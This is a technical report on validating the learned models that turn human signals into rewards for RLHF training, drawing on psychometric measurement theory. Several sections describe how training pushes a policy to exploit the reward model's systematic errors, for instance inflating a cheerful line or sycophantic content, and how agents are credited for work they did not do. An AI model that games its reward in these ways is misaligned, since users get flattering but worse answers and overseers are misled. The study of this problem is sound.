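# Validating a Learned Interpreter Between Human Signals and the Reward

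## What the interpreter measures, and the terms for judging a measurement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system, usually a large language model, on evidence of what people prefer. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a helpful answer. People can still say which of two answers they like better, and they often show their preferences without being asked, by thanking the system or repeating the question. A learned model turns this evidence into a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the AI system so that its outputs receive higher rewards.

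The interpreter is the learned model between human signals and the reward, and it works as a measuring instrument. It takes in a human signal and outputs a score for how much people prefer an outcome. A human signal is any observed behaviour that can serve as evidence of preference, such as a rating, a choice, a reply, a click or a facial expression. Nobody can observe the preference itself. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and self-esteem. They call these constructs and estimate them from answers to test items, and many of their methods for judging such estimates also apply to the interpreter's scores. Here the construct is the target preference. The policy is the system trained to get high scores from the interpreter.

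In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three unstated assumptions that ordinary RLHF makes when it infers preferences from human signals: each person has a preference about a given response, the rating task captures it, and combining the ratings of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are reasonable where one answer is clearly better than another, but much less safe for judgements about harm, political neutrality or controversial advice, where a rater may have no settled view to report.

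### One answer on its way to becoming a reward

For example, a user asks an invented chat assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up the paid invoices in a list. The assistant supplies one with a line of explanation, and the user copies it and writes "Great, thanks!" The copying and the reply are the human signals. A first interpreter uses these signals to score the answer 7 (an invented figure, like every other number for this assistant). The company stores the question, the answer and the score alongside thousands of others. It uses these records to train a second interpreter, which scores an answer from the question and the answer alone, before any user has seen it. The policy then writes new answers to old questions, and the second interpreter's scores for them are the reward. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. The following week, users reply to the changed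 policy's answers.

The 7 should represent how much the user prefers having this answer. Suppose the formula skips invoices whose amounts someone typed as text, and the user thanks the assistant without noticing. The target preference could be the user's pleasure at that moment, or their verdict a month later when the accounts don't balance. The company has to decide which one it means before it measures anything, as did the researchers who applied measurement theory to behaviour on Twitter.

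Real conversations contain such signals. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a user who wants a one-word answer, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only". The complaint identifies exactly what was wrong, even though the user gave no rating. It is less clear how much a model can learn from such replies. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of chat logs and tested whether it helps to use the content of the feedback as well as its positive or negative direction. It helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

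The absence of a signal is harder to interpret than a complaint. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models an observed copy as the product of two yes-or-no variables, whether the user is satisfied and whether the user acts on that satisfaction, so a copy requires both. When there is no copy, the user may be dissatisfied, or may be satisfied but have no reason to copy the answer. The second case is common in open-ended chat, where people rarely copy anything, and less common with factual questions, where they copy good answers into their notes. An interpreter that treated every uncopied answer as bad would therefore penalize answers for being conversational.

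### Decoders and predictors

The invented company runs two interpreters in sequence. The first, a decoder, reads a signal that a person has given. The second, a predictor, has learned from past signals and scores an output without a new one. Most of the literature calls a predictor a reward model.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a neural network to interpret facial reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi move around a grid. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the viewers in proportion to the taxi's earnings, so that they had a reason to want what the reward function favoured, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research. The network learned to infer from a viewer's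 facial movements and head motion which of the three events the viewer had just seen. Because it received information only about the face, and none about the taxi, the researchers could try it on another task.

The network had modest success. On recordings kept out of training, it ranked the three events better than chance. In live sessions with ten new viewers, the taxi adjusted its behaviour to their faces and did better than random driving in nine. For a robot sorting cans, the researchers pooled the viewers' reactions and ranked eight recorded attempts by how positive the faces looked. That ranking agreed with the true one at 0.70 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet when six of the researchers tried to do the network's job by eye on the taxi recordings, they averaged 0.21, and only one did significantly better than chance. Cui and colleagues point out that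 a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They could measure how well the reactions were interpreted only because they had fixed the true reward in advance and paid people by it, whereas a company reading its customers' replies has no known reward to check against.

A decoder can misread a user's reaction, or it can correctly read a reaction that is mistaken about the result. A better decoder fixes only the first problem. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports experiments that show both. Small language models worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a text decoder had accepted as successes. The decoder received the user's request and next words, but not the work itself. In a simulated shop, one version misclassified polite give-ups ("thank you so much for trying") as praise, and three of the five models that learned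 from it collapsed. A stricter version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it cut the share of give-ups and polite complaints read as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. But in a customer-service simulation where customers could not see the company's database, 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. It had read the customers correctly, because they were sincerely grateful for work that the agent had not done. All the users were simulated and the models were small, so the percentages may not hold for real customers, but the distinction between the two problems does not depend on them.

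Checking a decoder means asking whether it reads the signal correctly, whether the person knew enough for the signal to be worth reading, and whether someone else with the same opinion would have given the same signal. People who know that a system adapts to their reactions may also start to act for its benefit, a risk Cui and colleagues raise for their own method.

A predictor never meets the person. Its usual training material is pairs of answers to the same question, with a record of which one won. The invented company makes its pairs out of the decoder's scores, counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner. To get from wins and losses to scores, the trainer needs a behavioural assumption, that is, a rule for how preferences produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give in this form,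 where r is the score:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question would not change any predictions. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and pairwise choices alone cannot establish that a 7 on one question means the same as a 7 on another.

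The obvious check on a predictor is how often it picks the preferred answer in pairs it has not seen. High accuracy on this check is necessary but far from sufficient. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) draws on several lines of research to conclude that high accuracy on familiar kinds of data does not guarantee a well-aligned policy, and that averaging several predictors leaves some exploitable blind spots. If a decoder supplied the labels, a predictor that reproduced the decoder perfectly would also score 100% and inherit all of the decoder's mistakes, including those on polite give-ups. A predictor therefore needs to be tested on answers unlike those it learned from, and against something other than the decoder's verdicts.

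### What training does with the score

Training does not simply send the policy after the highest score. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the policy as it stood before this training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the penalty as 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The symbol β is the optimisation strength. When β is large the penalty is light, and the policy moves further in pursuit of reward. This objective has an exact solution:

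new policy(answer) = base policy(answer) × exp(β × reward(answer)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a given question add up to one. Training reweights the answers that the base policy would have given, raising or lowering each one's probability by a factor that depends exponentially on its score. A rare answer with a high score can become common, but the probability of an answer that the base policy would never give stays at zero.

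Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistant's base policy ends 10% of its answers with a cheerful line of encouragement, and the predictor scores those answers one point above the rest. The new policy writes the cheerful line 23% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 3, and 94% at β = 5, though the predictor's scores are the same in all three cases.

Training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it is the standard idealisation, and Liu and colleagues also give it in their statistical survey. They write the penalty weight as τ, which equals 1/β in this report's notation. For direct preference optimisation, which does not use a separate reward model, they call this weight β, so a large β in that literature means a weak push.

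### Target preference, systematic error and random error

The simplest account of a measurement splits the observed score into a true value and random error. Trochim, in *Measurement Error*, objects that some errors are not random, since they can affect most or all members of a group alike, and divides the error term in two. For an interpreter this gives:

score = target preference + systematic error + random error

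Random error changes from one repetition to the next and averages out over many, while systematic error recurs every time. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller equation from psychometrics, in which the score is a fixed bias, plus the construct multiplied by a "loading", plus noise. The loading is how strongly the score responds to the construct, and a loading of zero means it does not respond. In the simple sum, any bias, or a loading other than one, counts as part of the systematic error.

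Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would reappear if someone repeated the measurement. If the random error is independent of the other terms, reliability is the variance of the sum of the first two terms divided by the variance of the score. Systematic error is therefore part of the numerator and counts as reliable variation. *Classical Test Theory*, a textbook chapter, warns, in older vocabulary, that an influence that persists across repetitions becomes part of the "true score", so a test can be highly consistent and measure the wrong thing. A second textbook chapter, *Psychological Measurement*, gives the deliberately absurd example of measuring self-esteem by the length of the index finger, for which a ruler gives nearly the same reading every time.

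The chat assistant's decoder can also make a less absurd error. Suppose some users are curt and others effusive, and the decoder mistakes effusive wording for enthusiasm about the answer. It scores answers to curt users 2 points too low and answers to effusive users 3 points too high. Each user replies twice, a day apart. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | User | Target preference | Systematic error | First score | Second score |
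|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | curt | 8 | −2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| B | curt | 6 | −2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| C | effusive | 4 | +3 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| D | effusive | 2 | +3 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The correlation between the first and second scores is 0.99, so the decoder is extremely reliable by the usual standard, but its scores have zero correlation with the target preference. Averaging a thousand repeated measurements would remove the small random errors, but the correlation with the target preference would still be zero.

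Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as the target preference. An interpreter can have it for one reading or use of the score and lack it for another. In the table, the decoder correctly orders A above B and C above D. That works for comparing answers within one type of user, but ranking all four by score would wrongly put C first. Human raters can also be reliable without being valid. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give steady ratings that reflect a genuine preference, but about a different construct from the one the developer intended.

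The scores in the table lack measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use the psychometrician William Meredith's definition, which requires people at the same level of the construct to have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. For an interpreter, this means equal target preferences should get the same distribution of scores whatever the group, language or context. In the table, a target preference of 6 gets a score of about 4 when the user is curt and about 9 when the user is effusive. A single item can also lack invariance. The phrase "not bad", for instance, is high praise from some speakers and faint praise from others. If the decoder scores it differently for two groups who are equally pleased, the item shows differential item functioning. Invariance has several formal levels, some stricter than others. Without any of it, a difference in average score between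 two groups could reflect a difference in preference or in how people express it, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

### A score that the policy searches

All these terms come from testing people, which relies on test-takers belonging to the population the test was calibrated on. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality inventory for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and stress that its scores can lose their meaning outside that group. An interpreter does not meet this condition, because training changes the population of answers it has to score. Test-takers sometimes fake or practise, but training adjusts a policy thousands of times towards whatever earns a higher mark.

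Putting the error equation into the formula for the trained policy makes the problem plain. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the weight on each answer becomes

exp(β × target preference) × exp(β × systematic error) × exp(β × random error)

and a point of systematic error pushes the policy as hard as a point of target preference. The cheerful line of encouragement rose from 10% of answers to 94% on a lead of one point. If users thank the assistant more warmly for that line but find the answers no more useful, the entire rise is due to error.

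Random errors in the data can also become stable errors in a predictor. A decoder's random errors vary from reply to reply, so they cancel over many replies, but a predictor is a fixed function once trained. If the users who received numbered lists last month happened to be in a good mood, the predictor may have learned to favour numbered lists. It will then favour them each time the policy writes one, and training can find and exploit that error.

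The penalty restrains this search whether the gains are good or bad. It also makes it hard to validate an interpreter before training, because only the base policy's answers are available to check. In a sample of 100, about ten would end with the cheerful line, enough for an attentive reviewer to notice the inflated scores. If the base policy wrote that line only once in a thousand answers, the sample would probably contain none, but training at β = 5 would still raise its frequency to about 13% of the assistant's answers.

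## Stating what should be measured and how signals are assumed to reveal it

Before testing an interpreter, developers need to write down the preference they want to measure and how they assume behaviour reveals it. A click is evidence of a preference only under some assumption about why people click, and the same click can be evidence for or against that preference depending on the assumption.

### Defining the target preference

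A definition has to specify whose preference is being measured, what it is about and when the person holds it. For the invented chat assistant, "users like the answer" makes none of these clear. The person could be the user who asked for the formula or the accountant who later relies on the spreadsheet, and they could be judging the formula, the explanation or the whole conversation. The company might write "how strongly the user who asked would prefer this answer to the assistant's other possible answers, after a month of using it". It could then test an interpreter against this definition, for example by asking a sample of users for their preferences a month later.

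Ghafouri and colleagues note that ratings measure the target well only if raters share an understanding of what they are judging and hold views that persist across time and context. Raters can easily interpret "helpful" differently, because it can mean informative, actionable, or emotionally supportive. A company that cares about all three has to say how it trades them off or measure them separately.

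Persistence is a problem for any definition, since people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked. In the psychological research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher, and they decide differently when a "90% survival rate" becomes a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues still accept choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, as long as the variation comes from considerations the person really weighs and not from the wording or order of the options. A definition can allow for variation by naming the conditions to average over, such as both orders of presentation. Asking later does not remove the difficulty, because after a month the user knows the consequences but may have forgotten the answer.

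### From preferences to choices

The Bradley–Terry model is one form of noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually choose the option they value more and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. Economists and psychologists call the same idea the Luce–Shepard choice rule and use it to describe choice in general.

The mistakes are useful because their frequency indicates how far apart two options are. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) shows this with a gamble that has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points, while declining it gives 0. People who compared the outcomes without error would always rank winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize was 9 points or 11. Their choices would therefore never reveal whether to gamble, even though the gamble is worth taking only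 if the prize is 11.

Noisy rationality needs more detail when people compare sequences of actions, such as two clips of a delivery van. The usual version adds up the rewards within each clip, a sum called the partial return, and assumes that people tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox and colleagues propose using regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a predictable result,

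regret = value at start − (reward during clip + value at end)

where the value of a position is the total reward that an ideal driver would go on to collect from there. The choice rule is still the Bradley–Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the score, so people tend to prefer the clip with less regret.

Suppose a van loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. In the first clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the second it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual rule predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, since the van in the second clip wastes two steps and adds two more to its journey. The regret rule predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

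To see which rule fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rewards in a delivery game and asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The prediction loss, where lower is better, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for coin-flipping. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for people's actual choices. Regret therefore fits better, but neither rule predicts individual choices well. With larger training sets, both rules led to near-optimal driving, but the researchers had collected extra comparisons specifically to help the partial-return rule, and without them it did worse than random driving.

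Regret also requires people to recognise good behaviour and to prefer a sound decision with bad luck to a foolish one with good luck, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. The delivery game could not test that preference because it had no luck in it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that in a game without luck, ranking clips by regret is equivalent to ranking them by how much they improve the van's prospects. So the workers may have been judging where the van ended up rather than how well someone drove it.

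The difference between the rules hardly matters for most chat training, where people usually compare single answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that such comparisons largely remove it. The difference would matter if the assistant spent 50 steps reorganising a spreadsheet and users had to judge the job half-finished.

Someone judging a partly finished task also has to guess how the system will finish it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) builds this guess into the regret rule by replacing ideal behavior with the behavior the rater expects from the system. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, and an imperfect car trained on that preference may go over the edge. The paper's human study found that simple interventions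 could change raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities, and that these beliefs significantly affected their preferences. A recorded choice can therefore reflect the rater's opinion of both the system and the result.

Developers can also try to make people fit the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some raters the regret or partial return of each clip, trained others to apply one of the rules, and for others changed only the question on the screen. The first two methods brought raters close to the intended rule. But in a follow-up, trained raters who moved to a new task no longer conformed to one of the rules, possibly because of fatigue. Changing the question worked only for some rules in some settings. None of these methods helps with spontaneous feedback such as "Great, thanks!", because the company never asked the user a question that it could reword.

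### Learning what an unfamiliar signal means

Choice rules apply when people pick between options, but a decoder may have to interpret gestures, brain signals or free text, for which nobody has written a rule. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, study a system that learns to interpret such signals without seeing a reward. They assume that each action either succeeds or fails, and that once this outcome is fixed, the person's signal doesn't depend on the situation or the action, which is called the conditional independence assumption.

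It gives a simple result. Let s be the decoder's average output after a success and f its average output after a failure. Under the assumption, s and f are the same whatever policy produced the outcomes. A policy that succeeds with probability v therefore gets an average decoded score of v × s + (1 − v) × f. Subtracting the score of a policy known to be bad leaves

difference in decoded scores = (v − v of the bad policy) × (s − f)

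The algorithm looks for the policy and decoder that maximize this product. The product is positive for a good policy with a correct decoder, since both factors are positive, but also for a terrible policy with a reversed decoder, since both are negative. The bad policy's success rate determines which product is larger. With ten possible actions, random guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so a perfect policy can beat it by 90 percentage points, while the worst can fall below it by only 10. With two actions, random guessing succeeds half the time, and the correct and reversed solutions tie.

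Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The system guessed which digit an image showed, then received a picture of a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it was right. It was not told which picture meant success. It learned to identify 82.2% of digits, compared with 85.6% for a system that saw the true reward. Each figure is an average over 16 runs, and results varied by more than four points between runs, so withholding the true reward lowered accuracy only slightly.

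The signal here was designed to meet the assumption. Xie and colleagues think the assumption is also reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has personal ways of expressing approval, so the method might suit decoders fitted to each user. Written replies fit the assumption less well. Although "Great, thanks!" could follow almost any good answer, a reply like "the second formula works" depends on what the assistant wrote.

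Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, show how badly the original method can fail when the signal contains the action. In their example, the system sees a number from 1 to 10 and should repeat it. The signal is the system's own answer, plus one if the answer was right, with 10 wrapping round to 0. A perfect policy produces every signal equally often, and so does random guessing, so no decoder gives the perfect policy any advantage. Now take a policy that always answers 1. It is wrong nine times out of ten, and each time the signal is 1. A decoder that reads 1 as success gives this policy an average of 0.9, against 0.1 for random guessing, and the original method prefers it to the perfect policy. (The paper pairs the policy with a decoder that reads 2 as success and reports an advantage of 0.9. By the paper's own rule for the signal,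 that pair has no advantage, while reading 1 as success gives 0.8. The conclusion is the same.)

Their revised method learns a separate decoder for each action, so the signal may depend on the action as well as on success, though still not on the situation. The researchers compared the methods on 271 classification datasets, with a signal consisting of the action and the true reward. The original method averaged 15.7% accuracy, worse than the 25.3% for choosing the same action every time. The revised method reached 35.7%, and a system that received the reward directly reached 58.0%. In a simulated brain-scanning task with three possible digits, the original method performed at chance, while the revised one scored between 64% and 89%, depending on the noise. A chat assistant rarely gives the same answer twice, so it could not learn a separate decoder for each answer. It would have to group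 answers and assume that users respond the same way to every answer in a group.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

The revised method also needs outside knowledge of success rates, this time for each action. The researchers show that without it, two worlds can produce identical signals even though every success in one is a failure in the other. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general version of this result for human behaviour.

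They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function whatever, some planner connects the two. Take a user who thanks the assistant for every correct formula:

- The user wants correct formulas and expresses this sensibly.
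- The user wants wrong formulas and systematically acts against that wish.
- The user wants nothing, and thanks the assistant out of habit.
- The user wants only to do exactly what they do in each situation, including saying thanks.

All four explanations predict the same thank-yous. The reversal also affects the Bradley–Terry model. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the data are equally consistent with A being one point better and the raters mostly right, or B being one point better and the raters mostly wrong.

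More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking people what they want does not help either, because their answers are also behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that works here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can compute the person's behaviour from the sensible explanation, and a few more lines can turn that behaviour into the habit explanation. So the habit explanation is at most slightly more complex than the sensible one, and it is probably simpler, because it leaves out which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. The reversed explanation differs from the sensible one only in the signs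 of the reward and the planner, so it is about as simple.

These results depend on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict them to languages they consider reasonable. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is the more complex one, and support this with examples such as how hard it is to say exactly how much an irrelevant number sways what a person will pay for chocolate or wine. The reversal does not depend on that conjecture and is the more serious result for an interpreter.

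People often agree in their judgments of one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as acting sensibly, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. An interpreter needs such assumptions too, because it could predict users' next replies perfectly and still infer the opposite of their preferences. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but a strong one, since it treats mistakes as random when many human mistakes are systematic.

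### Using one known signal to interpret the rest

An anchor is a narrower assumption. The developer assumes that the relation between one signal and the target preference is known, and uses it to interpret the other signals. The known-bad policy in interaction-grounded learning plays a similar role because it fixes which signals count as good.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on Twitter, with data from millions of users. A user may reply to a tweet in anger or watch a video out of temptation, so the researchers did not want to treat every interaction as approval. They represented value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. They used the "See less often" button as their anchor, assuming that users never press it on a notification they value, so P(V = 1 | button pressed) = 0.

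The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a "Bad answer" button on the invented assistant. Suppose users value half of its answers and press the button only on answers they do not value. They ask a follow-up question after 20% of all answers, and after 10% of the answers on which they press the button (all invented figures). Suppose also that, among answers without value, pressing the button has nothing to do with asking a follow-up. Then follow-ups come after 10% of all the answers without value. Those answers are half of the total, so they account for 5 of the 20 percentage points. The other 15 come from valued answers, and an answer with a follow-up has a 75% chance of being valued. In general, with a prior of 0.5,

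P(valued | behaviour) = 1 − 0.5 × P(behaviour | button pressed) / P(behaviour)

If users had instead asked a follow-up about 50% of the answers on which they pressed the button, the formula would give −25%. A probability can't be negative, so an assumption must be wrong. Perhaps users ask a follow-up to check an answer before they reject it.

Milli and colleagues prove that an anchor can identify the probability of value in more complicated cases, where behaviours depend on one another, if it meets three conditions:

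- Value sensitivity: whatever else the user does, the chance of pressing the button differs between notifications with and without value.
- No children: no other behaviour in the model depends on the button. This is plausible if pressing it is usually the last thing a user does.
- One-sided conditional independence: once a user has pressed the button, the behaviours that led up to it provide no further information about value.

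The researchers set the probability of value after a press at exactly zero, so the independence condition holds automatically, because no further information can change a certainty. The argument then depends entirely on the claim that nobody presses the button on a notification they value. The button's label makes that doubtful, as a user could enjoy a notification and still want fewer like it. Value sensitivity is also doubtful, because the button appears only in Twitter's notifications tab. People who see a notification only on their phone's home screen cannot press it, whether they value the notification or not.

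### Three models of the same Twitter data

The proof also requires a diagram of which behaviours depend directly on which others. Milli and colleagues compared three diagrams. In the naive model, all behaviours are independent once value is fixed, as in the assistant example. The prerequisite model adds required steps, such as opening a notification before replying to the tweet. The full model also lets the chance of pressing "See less often" depend on whether the user has clicked or opened the notification. The table gives the probability of value after some of the 13 behaviours, with negative results set to zero, as the researchers did.

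| Behaviour | Naive model | Prerequisite model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking in the notifications tab | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favouriting | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Staying more than 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |

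The naive model gave eight of the 13 behaviours a negative probability. For a click, the probability was −1.194. By the formula above, this means users who pressed "See less often" were about 4.4 times as likely as average to have clicked. One reason is that both actions take place in the notifications tab.

The prerequisite model removed most of the impossible values but put the probability of value after a click at 0.316, below the prior of 0.5, which made a click evidence against value. The researchers then found that people tended to click or open a notification before pressing the button, probably to see what it was. Adding that dependence to the model raised the probability to 0.652. All three models used the same anchor and data, so the assumed relation between looking at a notification and complaining about it decided whether a click counted for or against the notification.

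Milli and colleagues judged the models by what psychometricians call internal structure, meaning whether the variables relate to each other as theory predicts. They expected every behaviour except opting out to raise the probability of value above 0.5, and stronger signals such as favouriting to raise it more than clicking. The full model met these expectations, but this is weak evidence that it measures value, because the researchers had added its last arrows in response to the previous model failing the same check. The check also assumes much of what the researchers set out to question. If most replies on Twitter were angry, a correct model would lower the probability of value after a reply and fail the check. The full model also treated a long session in the app as a stronger sign of value when the notification had brought the user there (0.906) than when the user was already in the app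 (0.641). This is somewhat better evidence, because the distinction is sensible and the researchers do not mention adjusting the model to get it. They did not compare the scores with users' own statements about what they valued, though they recommend doing so.

The researchers chose several inputs themselves, including a prior of 0.5, which they argue matters little because it only rescales the results. In the naive model, changing the prior leaves the order of the behaviours unchanged but affects which results look impossible. With a prior of 0.9, the same data would give 0.56 for a click, which is a possible probability but still evidence against value.

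The full model also needed estimates of how often people click, open or see notifications they value, and how often they do so with notifications they don't value. The researchers made these estimates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with others that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people click on 4% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones (invented figures). Under those assumptions, they click on 16% of the notifications they value. If users valued a fifth of the random notifications instead of none, the figure would be 20%.

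The comparison also assumes that people respond to notifications they value in the same way whether the algorithm or chance selected them, and likewise for notifications they don't value. Milli and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail. An algorithm that Twitter had trained to attract clicks would select notifications that people click for reasons other than value, such as a headline that withholds the main fact. The calculation would then count the extra clicks as signs of value, bringing back the confusion the anchor was meant to remove.

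The choice of anchor also affects which preference the interpreter measures. For the invented assistant, "Great, thanks!" would be a poor anchor, since the user in the invoice example was grateful for a faulty formula. The "Bad answer" button would work if the target is immediate dissatisfaction, but a user who has not noticed the missing invoices will not press it. If the target is the user's verdict after a month, the anchor has to be later evidence, such as a user returning to report that the totals were wrong. Some of those users will have caused the error themselves elsewhere in the spreadsheet, so the company would need to check a sample of complaints to find out how often the formula was at fault, instead of setting that figure at 100% by hand.

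## What a wrong assumption about behaviour does to the inferred reward

In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, leaving out one dependence reversed the inferred meaning of a click. Other mistakes in a behavioural assumption do no harm. Most of the theory about which mistakes matter comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from what they do in a task, such as the route they drive. Of the two groups that have studied the question there, one is cautiously optimistic that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards, while the other finds that a tiny error can ruin the inference.

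### A nearly correct model can give the wrong reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe a reward by a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A learner picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable under its assumed model of the person. The researchers compare these with the parameters it would pick from the same data under the true model, so the difference measures the effect of the wrong assumption without ordinary sampling error.

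Their first result shows that a small error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. This holds for any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model, any recorded data and any tolerance, however small. A person could truly behave in a way that stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every situation and for every reward, but still makes the squared error in the inferred parameters more than half the largest possible.

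In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and a parameter on the same scale determines which end they prefer. The learner sees a single choice, at 1, and infers a parameter near 1. But people whose parameter is almost 0 are vastly more likely than the learner assumes to pick a point in a tiny interval around 1, so under the true behaviour the parameter that best explains the choice is close to 0. The true and assumed behaviour are still close by the usual measure, because the interval is so narrow that it holds very little probability.

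Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions in the data. A milder version could still affect a chat decoder. Suppose, using invented figures, that users write "cheers for that" after one good answer in 100,000, and the decoder assumes they write it after one bad answer in a million. If they actually write it sarcastically after one bad answer in a thousand, the assumption is wrong about only 0.1% of the replies to bad answers. But the decoder treats the phrase as ten-to-one evidence of a good answer when it is hundred-to-one evidence of a bad one. The error would barely affect an average over thousands of varied replies, but it would reverse the score of an answer that gets mainly this reply.

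### A condition that limits the error

The second result adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, and the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Both the true and the assumed behaviour must meet this condition. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

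The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, measured between true and assumed behaviour and averaged over the situations the person actually reaches. If c is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.004, the mean squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Halving that limit would require a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The constant c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. For a Bradley–Terry choice between two answers, A and B, the curvature is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance that A wins. It is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 when A wins 99% of the time. The same small mistake about behaviour therefore causes a larger error in the inferred reward when the comparison is lopsided. If people choose A 99% of the time where the assumed rule predicts 98%, the inferred lead is 0.70 points too large, compared with 0.04 points if they choose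 A 51% of the time where the rule predicts 50%.

The condition means that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this, but they give a simple counterexample, a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move if an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Chat signals could easily violate the condition in the same way. If users write long replies to answers that delight or infuriate them, and short replies to everything else, a long reply is compatible with both a very high and a very low target preference. The bound does not cover such a signal, and the researchers warn that relying on it where the condition fails could lead to very bad inferences without anyone noticing.

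### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues then simulated biased people in three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells. A person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value, which lay between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move and pursued the goal too readily. Others gave too little weight to the future and settled for the waypoint. In both cases the reward error grew less than in proportion to the divergence.

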